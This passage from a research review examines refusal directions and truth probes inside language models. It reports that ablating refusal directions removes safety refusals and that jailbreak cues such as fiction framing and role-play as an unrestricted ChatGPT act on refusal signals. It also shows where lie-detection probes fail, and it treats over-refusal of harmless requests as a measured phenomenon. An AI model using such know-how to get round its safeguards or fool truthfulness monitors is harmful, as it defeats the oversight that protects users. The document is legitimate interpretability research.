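Models also decline harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Of the next two, one covers requests for things the model cannot do, such as transcribing an audio file, and the other covers questions that treat it as a person ("humanizing" requests). Two more cover incomplete requests and requests with no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a dataset built to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful.

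In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the team computed a difference in means for each category from 32 requests that called for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between over-refusal and incomplete requests. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosine similarities above 0.95.

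A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two categories and for the benign prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. This would happen even if the categories had nothing in common except being different from the benign prompts. The cosine of 0.92 is harder to explain this way and suggests that the model represents hate speech and crime requests similarly.

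#### Adding the directions

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. They had chosen the prompts so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 88% of both groups whichever direction they used. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly for most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal only to 65–70% in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

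The team describes the directions as a single control knob for refusal. But if the steering is strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything, their effects have little room to differ. The table shows how often Gemma refused benign prompts at three strengths.

| Direction added | Strength 30 (%) | Strength 60 (%) | Strength 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 66 | 100 | 100 |
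| General safety | 59 | 99 | 100 |
| Over-refusal | 65 | 96 | 98 |
| Indeterminate requests | 40 | 71 | 90 |
| Unsupported requests | 38 | 69 | 96 |
| Humanizing requests | 38 | 66 | 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 38 | 47 | 88 |

The effects are nearly identical only at the highest strength. At a strength of 60, the safety directions already made Gemma refuse almost every benign prompt, while with the other directions Gemma still answered between about a third and a half of them.

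The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it could not understand the question. In Gemma, every refusal produced by the humanizing direction cited the model's own limits, but in Llama and Qwen the most common reason given under that direction was safety.

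These differences could come from the subject of the prompts rather than the type of refusal. To test this, the team rewrote prompts to keep their subject but call for a different type of refusal, then recomputed the directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by at most seven, and two of them moved it slightly the wrong way. This is modest evidence that the directions correspond to the reason for refusing.

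#### Removing a safety direction

Removing a direction is a better test than adding one, because if all refusals depended on a single direction, removing it should stop them all. Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety requests and measured how often each model still refused. They used 47 prompts per category, all of which a model should not comply with.

| Category of request | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen 7B (%) |
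|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Indeterminate | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Unsupported | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Safety, from the same dataset as the four above | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| General safety | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Over-refusal dataset | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics, advice | 0 to 6 | 2 to 11 | 0 to 11 |

Refusal rates in the four non-safety categories mostly remained at around 30% to 50%, while most safety refusals disappeared. The contrast is clearest in Gemma. Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety requests, a higher rate than in three of the four non-safety categories. The figures for Llama and Qwen are also harder to interpret because the team selected the prompts based on what Gemma refused, and the other two models may never have refused some of them.

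The results also depend heavily on how the direction is computed. Removing Gemma's general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of its refusals on a pool of requests from all categories. Removing another direction, computed from 32 selected requests in the same source dataset, stopped 76%. When removing a direction fails to stop refusals, the cause may therefore be a poor average rather than a separate mechanism.

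The successful direction is a better comparison because it clearly captured something that safety refusals depend on. In Gemma, removing it stopped 96% of safety and content-policy refusals but only 25% of refusals for lack of ability or information. The gap was smaller in Qwen, at 92% and 76%, and in Llama, at 65% and 53%. At least in Gemma, then, the second kind of refusal seems to depend on something besides the safety direction.

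Joad and colleagues also argue for a common component, because a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped refusals broadly. In their summary, they report that this direction stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. However, their detailed results list the same figures under directions computed in other ways. The direction from an even mixture stopped an average of 35% of refusals in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma over five samples. This is still more than most single-category directions stopped, but it is weaker evidence for a component common to all refusals.

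### Shared and specific components

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of components and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 components per layer. For each category, the team ranked the components by how much more often they were active before the model refused a harmful request than before it answered a benign one.

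Adding the average direction of the top ten components in each list was enough to raise refusal of both harmful and benign requests, much as adding the category's own direction had. Randomly chosen components had much weaker effects. Summing the refusal components active on a prompt also gave a direction close to the category's, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97.

The team then compared the top 1,000 components for each category. At the layer they used for steering, any two lists shared at least 767 components, and some pairs shared more than 950. The remaining components appeared on only one or a few lists. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a reusable core, plus more specialised components that affect its style. Under this account, the 11 directions point different ways because each gives different weights to largely the same components.

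The size of the core is uncertain. The paper states that 893 components appear on all 11 lists at this layer, but that cannot be right if two of the lists have only 767 in common. Lists of 1,000 may also be too long to measure the core. An autoencoder leaves most components at zero on any given token, so many entries may hardly separate refused requests from answered ones. Ten components were enough for steering, and the overlap among those would be better evidence about a functional core.

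The meaning of the components is also unclear. The team had GPT-4 label them from the prompts that activated them most. Its labels for some of the specialised components included requests for audio transcription, for exact predictions and for help with crimes. These labels describe what the user asked for, so the components may detect kinds of request rather than produce kinds of refusal. GPT-4 gave one component a label about harmful public messages when it saw examples from all the datasets, and a label about unsupported media when it saw only requests beyond the model's abilities. The component may respond to a property common to both, or the labels may just reflect the examples GPT-4 saw.

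### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model could also use separate directions for different steps in handling the same request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, to separate harmfulness from refusal. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

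At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token before the reply, activations grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse, so the harmful requests that it answered resembled harmless ones that it answered.

The template tokens seem to help produce refusals. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2.

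The team computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Directions from different tokens might differ for reasons unrelated to what they represent, so the team also compared the effects of adding each direction. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused much less refusal.

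A second test separated the two directions more clearly. After each request, the team asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treated the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

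This is good evidence that the refusal direction does not just measure harm. If it did, adding it should have produced "Certainly" too. Subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so it may favour negative replies in general. That would explain how it can cause refusals without changing the model's assessment of the request.

Even with this separation, models may not represent some harmful requests as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the end of the request and applied it to harmful requests that each model had answered. It classified 94% of them as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama 2 seems to have represented most of these requests as harmful and answered them anyway. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have answered many of them because they never clearly represented the harm.

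Jailbreaks can also act on either step. Some persuasive rewordings of harmful requests made them look harmless at the end of the request. Nonsense strings and elaborate prompt templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, though the measure of harmfulness sometimes stayed high.

The team reports that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do. This would fit a process in which several assessments of harm lead to a common decision to refuse. The result is also compatible with the findings of Joad and colleagues. Their refusal directions were most alike among safety categories and differed most from those for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

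### What safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model before and after extra safety training, whereas the studies described so far compare different requests in one finished model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The average harmfulness score of its replies to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

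The team fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it. They split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounted for. In the first ten layers of the model trained on example refusals, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change. The number of directions needed rose to a peak around layer 20.

In later layers, the largest direction, which Pan and colleagues call dominant, predicted whether the model would refuse. To interpret the smaller ones, they traced which words in a prompt contributed most to each. In one worked example, a direction at layer 14 responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Another responded to the pieces of the name "ChatGPT" in a prompt that told the model to play a version of ChatGPT without safety rules. A third responded to "happy" and "help" in an instruction to begin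 the reply by agreeing.

These smaller directions partly contribute to the dominant one. In the same example, Pan and colleagues estimated how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. The largest direction at layer 14 scored 0.52, the directions for role-playing as ChatGPT and for agreeing to help each scored 0.09, and the direction for fiction scored −0.11. They also found that removing certain trigger words from harmful prompts could reduce refusal even after the safety training. The model had apparently learned to refuse partly by recognising familiar features of jailbreaks.

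Ordinary refusal directions may combine several such signals. In early layers, a direction trained to separate refused requests from answered ones predicted refusal better than the dominant direction did. No single direction from the safety training closely matched it in those layers, although the best of the first 100 was nearly as accurate. This last result is only suggestive, because picking the best of 100 makes a high score easier to obtain.

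The analysis covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one narrow kind of training. The model already refused many harmful requests before this training, and comparing it before and after shows only what the training changed. If the model could already recognise harmful content, for example, that ability might not appear among the new directions.

### One mechanism with many handles, or several that meet

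The evidence on refusals of harmful requests mostly fits a single process that researchers can influence at many points. A cone of refusal directions can arise from a single sum, and directions for different safety categories are similar and have similar effects when added. The split between harmfulness and refusal also fits, since judging a request and then declining it can be two steps in one process. The smaller directions found by Pan and colleagues seem to be inputs to this process, because they affect the dominant direction in later layers.

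The strongest evidence for several refusal mechanisms comes from refusals that have little to do with safety. In Gemma, removing a direction that accounted for nearly all safety refusals left most other refusals in place. Those other refusals must depend on a different mechanism, even if both kinds use similar components just before the reply. The difference is smaller in Llama and Qwen, so this may not hold for every model.

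The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are consistent with either one refusal mechanism or several. They are not duplicates, and removing several has a cumulative effect, but they could still be parts of a single sum that increase and decrease together. A more direct test would remove each direction separately and check whether the model then answers different kinds of request. It would favour separate mechanisms if one direction mattered for requests about weapons and another for requests about fraud, whereas if removing each direction weakened refusal equally for all requests, that would suggest they act on the same mechanism.

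All four studies used models released in 2024 or earlier, so they cannot explain informal reports that removing one direction works less well on newer models.

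## Testing truth probes on new datasets

Refusal is visible in a model's replies, so researchers could look for refusal directions by their effect on behaviour. Truth is harder to study this way, because a model can process a false sentence without any sign that it detected the falsehood. Most work on truth therefore starts with probes, which researchers train on one kind of statement and test on another. The results agree fairly well for simple facts, but not for statements that take several steps to check.

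### The first claim, from simple statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark made an influential early case for a truth direction that works across topics. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted statements the models would almost certainly understand, so that a probe would not fail just because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Most of their datasets use fixed templates to make statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, or which of two numbers is larger. They also negated statements with "not" and joined pairs with "and" or "or". As a harder test, they added three existing collections of more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims, the largest with about 32,000 statements.

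To decide where to place its probes, *The Geometry of Truth* gave the model two example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a false statement to label (Chicago is in Canada). It replaced the model's activations, one at a time, with those the model had produced for a true version (Toronto is in Canada). Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, pushed the model towards answering TRUE, so the probes read activations there.

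In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements with all three ways of fitting the probe. Probes generally transferred better in larger models, and plots of the activations suggest why. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction for both kinds.

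#### Truth or probability

A probe could succeed on statements like "Paris is in France" by detecting probable text, since they are both true and probable. In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model gave it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because France is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

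Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a control. They trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. A probe that also classifies negated statements correctly must therefore rely on something besides probability. The control does not rule out other clues in the wording, which need their own baselines.

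#### Changing the model's verdict

They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a direction to the activations at the end of false Spanish statements and measured how far the model's answer moved. Let $D$ be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. The effect is the fraction of the gap between false and true statements that the intervention closed:

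$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the corresponding figure for getting the model to label them false.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
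|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

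Directions found using sentences about cities changed whether the model labeled statements about Spanish words true or false. This is good evidence that the model uses something common to both topics. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction had a much larger effect than the logistic regression direction, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

The last row casts doubt on the claim that this shared feature is truth. A direction computed from nonfactual text, without truth labels, moved the 13B model 0.70 of the way from false to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is likely because truth and probability have a 0.95 correlation in the Spanish statements. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would have shown whether the shared feature is truth or probability.

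These experiments are now mainly of historical importance. They cover only simple, undisputed statements and one family of models, which Meta has since replaced. Later studies have confirmed that probes for simple facts transfer between topics. They have also found that the truth direction changes with the layer and the prompt, and that transfer fails when a statement is harder to check.

### Why a probe can invert on negated statements

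A probe trained only on affirmative statements can classify such statements about new cities almost perfectly and still give the false statement "Paris is not in France" a higher truth score than the true statement "Paris is not in Australia". Levinstein and Herrmann had already reported that an earlier truth classifier failed on negations, and concluded that it had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in its training data.

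Marks and Tegmark suggested that a model may represent how closely a city and a country are associated, separately from whether the sentence is true. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, the first for truth and the second for association, and association is the stronger signal at this layer.

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 3) |
| Paris is in Australia | False | (−1, −3) |
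| Paris is not in Australia | True | (1, −3) |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 3) |

The difference in means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 6). Along this direction, "Paris is not in Australia" scores 2 − 18 = −16 and "Paris is not in France" scores −2 + 18 = 16. The probe separates the negated statements cleanly but classifies them all wrongly, so its AUROC on them is 0.

If truth were the stronger signal, with strengths of 3 and 1 instead, the same method would give the direction (6, 2), and the probe would classify both negated statements correctly. If the two signals were equally strong, both statements would score 0 and the probe could not classify either one.

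Training on all four statements solves the problem in every case. Association is high in one true statement and low in the other, so it cancels out of the average, and the difference in means is (2, 0). This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mostly to negated statements about Spanish words.

### Two directions, and the layer where they balance

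Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation for the activations themselves. They approximated the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

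The equation makes the negation failure predictable. Affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. The overlap between these two directions is

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements will therefore transfer to negated ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, swap true and false if $t_P$ is longer, and perform at chance if they are equally long.

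The team fitted both directions to activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using six topics and their negations. Projections onto $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. On topics left out of the fitting, the AUROC for $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

To see whether two directions were enough, they subtracted each dataset's average activation, averaged the activations for its true and false statements separately, and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. The top two accounted for more than 60% of the variation and were almost parallel to $t_G$ and $t_P$. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or statements in German, did not produce a prominent third direction. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models and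 in the base version of Llama 3 8B.

The two directions accounted for 60% of the variation in averaged activations but only about 10% in the original activations, because averaging hides much of the variation among individual statements. Removing both directions also left true and false statements about cities separable, so some information about truth is specific to a topic.

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from the general direction, with an adjustment for whether a statement is negated. It reached 93.9% accuracy on new topics, while plain logistic regression trained on the same data reached 94.6%. Their detector therefore does not improve accuracy on simple statements when the training set includes negations.

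It did better on role-played conversations, such as one in which an estate agent must sell a house with hidden termites. It reached 93.8% on these, against 79% for logistic regression. But this result covers only the 104 of 208 replies that the first author had judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful.

#### The balance shifts with depth

These results all came from one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a close successor of the main model in *Truth is Universal*. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. From layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes handled negations well.

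The share of truth-related variance that each direction explains changes along with this. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% and $t_G$ for about 10%, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should invert on negated ones. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This is right about the even balance between the equation's two terms, which holds only around layer 12. The equation can still describe the other layers, with one term much smaller. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama 2 13B, where the directions separating true from false for city statements and for their negations were first opposite, then perpendicular, and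 finally the same. In both models, much of the negation failure seems to come from reading activations at too early a layer.

The choice of layer also complicates another explanation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure depends on how capable the model is. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and counted a success if the AUROC on the negated versions exceeded 0.5.

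| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. This criterion can select a layer where the separation reverses when statements are negated. For Llama 3.1 8B, it selected layer 12 in the base model and layer 13 in the chat model, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions in balance. Some of these failures might disappear a few layers later. Larger models may still represent truth more consistently, but showing this would require comparing models at many layers.

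### From statements to questions and answers

In practice, a truth probe would mostly have to judge answers to questions. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on other material in Llama 3.1 8B. They first checked that training a probe could not by itself create a truth direction. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, AUROC on new statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

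The probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three of the six topics. They also transferred to MMLU exam questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer, and to the model's own answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Transfer usually improved when the prompt contained worked examples. On MMLU, it hardly mattered whether some of those examples were wrong, so the probes seem to have tracked the truth of the final answer rather than the truthfulness of the prompt as a whole. They also tended to rank MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU did.

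Bao and colleagues put this transfer to practical use by filtering the model's TriviaQA answers with a probe. Of all the answers, 55.3% were right. Among the 80.3% that the probe rated as probably true, accuracy rose to 64.1%. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

#### Probes trained on the model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained a separate probe on each of seven question-answering datasets: three on factual recall, two on mathematics, one on biology and one on reading comprehension. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes transferred well among the three factual-recall datasets, but performance dropped sharply for most other pairs of training and test datasets. Results were similar in Phi 4 Mini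 and Llama 3.1 8B.

The probes' directions also differed. Two of the factual-recall datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, gave directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call the pairs below 0.5 near-orthogonal. That is too strong, because a cosine of 0.4 is far above chance for vectors of 3,584 numbers. The angle between two probes accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped in transfer.

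A second comparison used sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the selected coordinates overlapped. This is only limited evidence that the probes respond to different things, because when several coordinates carry similar information, each probe may keep a different one and drop the rest.

The poor transfer is harder to dismiss, because even probes trained on six of the tasks at once did not work well on the seventh. With the usual threshold, they accepted on average 34% of wrong answers and only 52% of right ones. A stricter threshold lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also lowered the share of right answers accepted to 24%.

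The disagreement with Bao and colleagues probably comes largely from the training data. Bao and colleagues trained on statements written so that the two classes differed in little besides truth, while Azizian and colleagues trained on the model's own answers, labelled by whether they were correct. Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, so a probe can learn to recognise what makes a question hard in biology or in arithmetic without learning anything about truth. A model may also give a wrong answer because it learned the fact incorrectly, and then there need not be any internal signal that the answer is false.

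The two teams also probed different layers. Azizian and colleagues got their main results from the last layer, where activations mostly serve to choose the next token, while Bao and colleagues probed layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. An experiment that varied the training data while keeping the model and layer fixed would show how much each difference matters.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Question-answering datasets differ in subject, difficulty and format, so when a probe trained on one fails on another, it is hard to tell why. Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty more systematically. Their factual tasks all draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, and their arithmetic tasks add one operation at a time.

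| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
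| Counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of the following are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, truth became readable to probes in the early to middle layers for the first four tasks, and considerably later for longer lists and arithmetic. The team compared transfer at layer 25, well past the layers where negation causes problems. A probe trained on single facts also worked on negations, pairs of facts and lists of two cities, but not on longer lists.

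The model may not be counting when a list has only two cities, since it can check each one separately. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, and its performance began to drop at three cities. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82 on them, so the activations did contain information about the right answer, but mostly not along the direction that worked for simpler statements.

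Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on those with two and worse still on those with three, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. But even a probe trained on three-operation equations had trouble separating true ones from false ones. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do the arithmetic. If it could not, these failures are weak evidence of how it represents truths it has worked out.

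A probe trained on single-operation arithmetic transferred surprisingly well to the three simplest factual tasks, averaging 0.96. Sums and city locations have little in common except that statements about them can be right or wrong, so this result is some of the best evidence for a direction shared across subjects. It also suggests that the number of steps limits transfer more than the change of subject does. However, tasks with more steps also use longer sentences, and the team could not rule out an effect of sentence length.

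#### Asking the model to judge

The probes described so far mostly read activations from a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the direction they found with the question was nearly perpendicular to the one without it. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the question format.

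Rewording the question or replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference to the directions. But leaving out "Answer" gave directions close to those from bare statements, so the question alone does not cause the change. Meaningless or neutral opening lines of the same length, followed by "Answer:", shifted the directions somewhat less.

One possible explanation is that the probe detects the yes or no that the model is about to output when it reaches "Answer:" after such a question. Marks and Tegmark had found in Llama 2 13B that activations at the end of the statement affected the model's verdict, while separate activations just before the reply already encoded the word TRUE or FALSE.

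The question also improved some kinds of transfer. With it, probes trained on single-operation arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the three simplest factual tasks. Asking for a judgment may lead the model to represent truth more uniformly. The probes may instead be detecting the yes-or-no answer that all these tasks now end in, which would not help an overseer whose model is lying. Transfer to longer lists remained poor in every format. It was also poor in the other three models the team studied, one more Llama and two Gemma models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

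### Why training might produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it is not obvious why they would track whether statements are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that they do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model can predict the next claim better by giving falsehoods a higher probability.

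The evidence came from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This result is only loosely related to the hypothesis, because labels of this kind generally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article with several "false" events may be an accurate report of things that did not happen.

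The main argument uses an artificial language. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can predict the second one better if it knows which case it is in. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving is

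$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

#### A signal made by cancellation

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a model with a single attention layer can make use of this. Let $e_x$ be the vector for subject $x$ and $u_y$ the vector that raises the probability of attribute $y$. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute for $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject that $y$ belongs to. After training, the layer adds a multiple of the following vector once it has read a subject and an attribute:

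$$\zeta(x, y) = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where the four coefficients are positive. The first two terms come from the subject and the last two from the attribute. If the attribute is correct, then $g^{-1}(y) = x$ and $g(x) = y$, so the terms cancel in pairs. With all coefficients equal to 1, the squared length of $\zeta$ is 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one.

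Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones, because what remains in a false pair points in a different direction for each combination of subject and attribute. Normalisation then rescales every activation to the same length. Components common to all examples take up more of that length when little is left over from $\zeta$, so true pairs end up further along these components, which gives a truth direction. The rescaling also makes the model assign a higher probability to the correct second attribute after a true pair, which improves its predictions.

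A one-layer model trained on 99% true examples memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at around the same time the model stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false one. The signal still formed with 99.9% true examples, but not when all the examples were true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences about real facts went through the same two stages.

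Two experiments on Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, were consistent with the hypothesis. The correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more likely again. Neither result shows that Llama computes truth by cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

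The mechanism checks whether an attribute matches its subject, much like the association signal behind the negation failure. The artificial language has no word for "not", and a signal that only checked for a match would mark true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. The mechanism therefore fits the polarity-sensitive direction in Llama's early layers better than the general direction that dominates in later layers. Training on negated sentences as well could teach a model to combine the match with the "not", since only the combined result would help it predict the next claim, but the team did not test this.

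The artificial language also has only one relation between subjects and attributes, and the team trained each English model on a single relation, such as where people work. These experiments show how a truth direction could form within one kind of fact, but not why a model would use the same direction for other kinds.

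## Whether a general truth direction exists when probes fail to transfer

If a truth probe fails on a new kind of statement, it has not found a direction that works for both the new statements and the ones it was trained on, but the model may still have one. Training on a single domain, meaning one kind of statement or task, does not separate what that domain shares with others from what is specific to it.

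### Two probes that both miss a common direction

Suppose that an activation holds three numbers. The average true statement minus the average false one is (1, 3, 0) in one domain and (1, −1, 3) in another. The first number rises with truth in both, but the cosine between the two differences is slightly negative:

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-1) + 0 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{11}} \approx -0.19.$$

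A difference-in-means probe from either domain scores true statements in the other domain 2 points lower, on average, than false ones. If individual statements stay close to their averages, each probe has an AUROC near 0 outside its own domain. Yet the direction (1, 0, 0) scores true statements 1 point higher, on average, than false ones in both domains.

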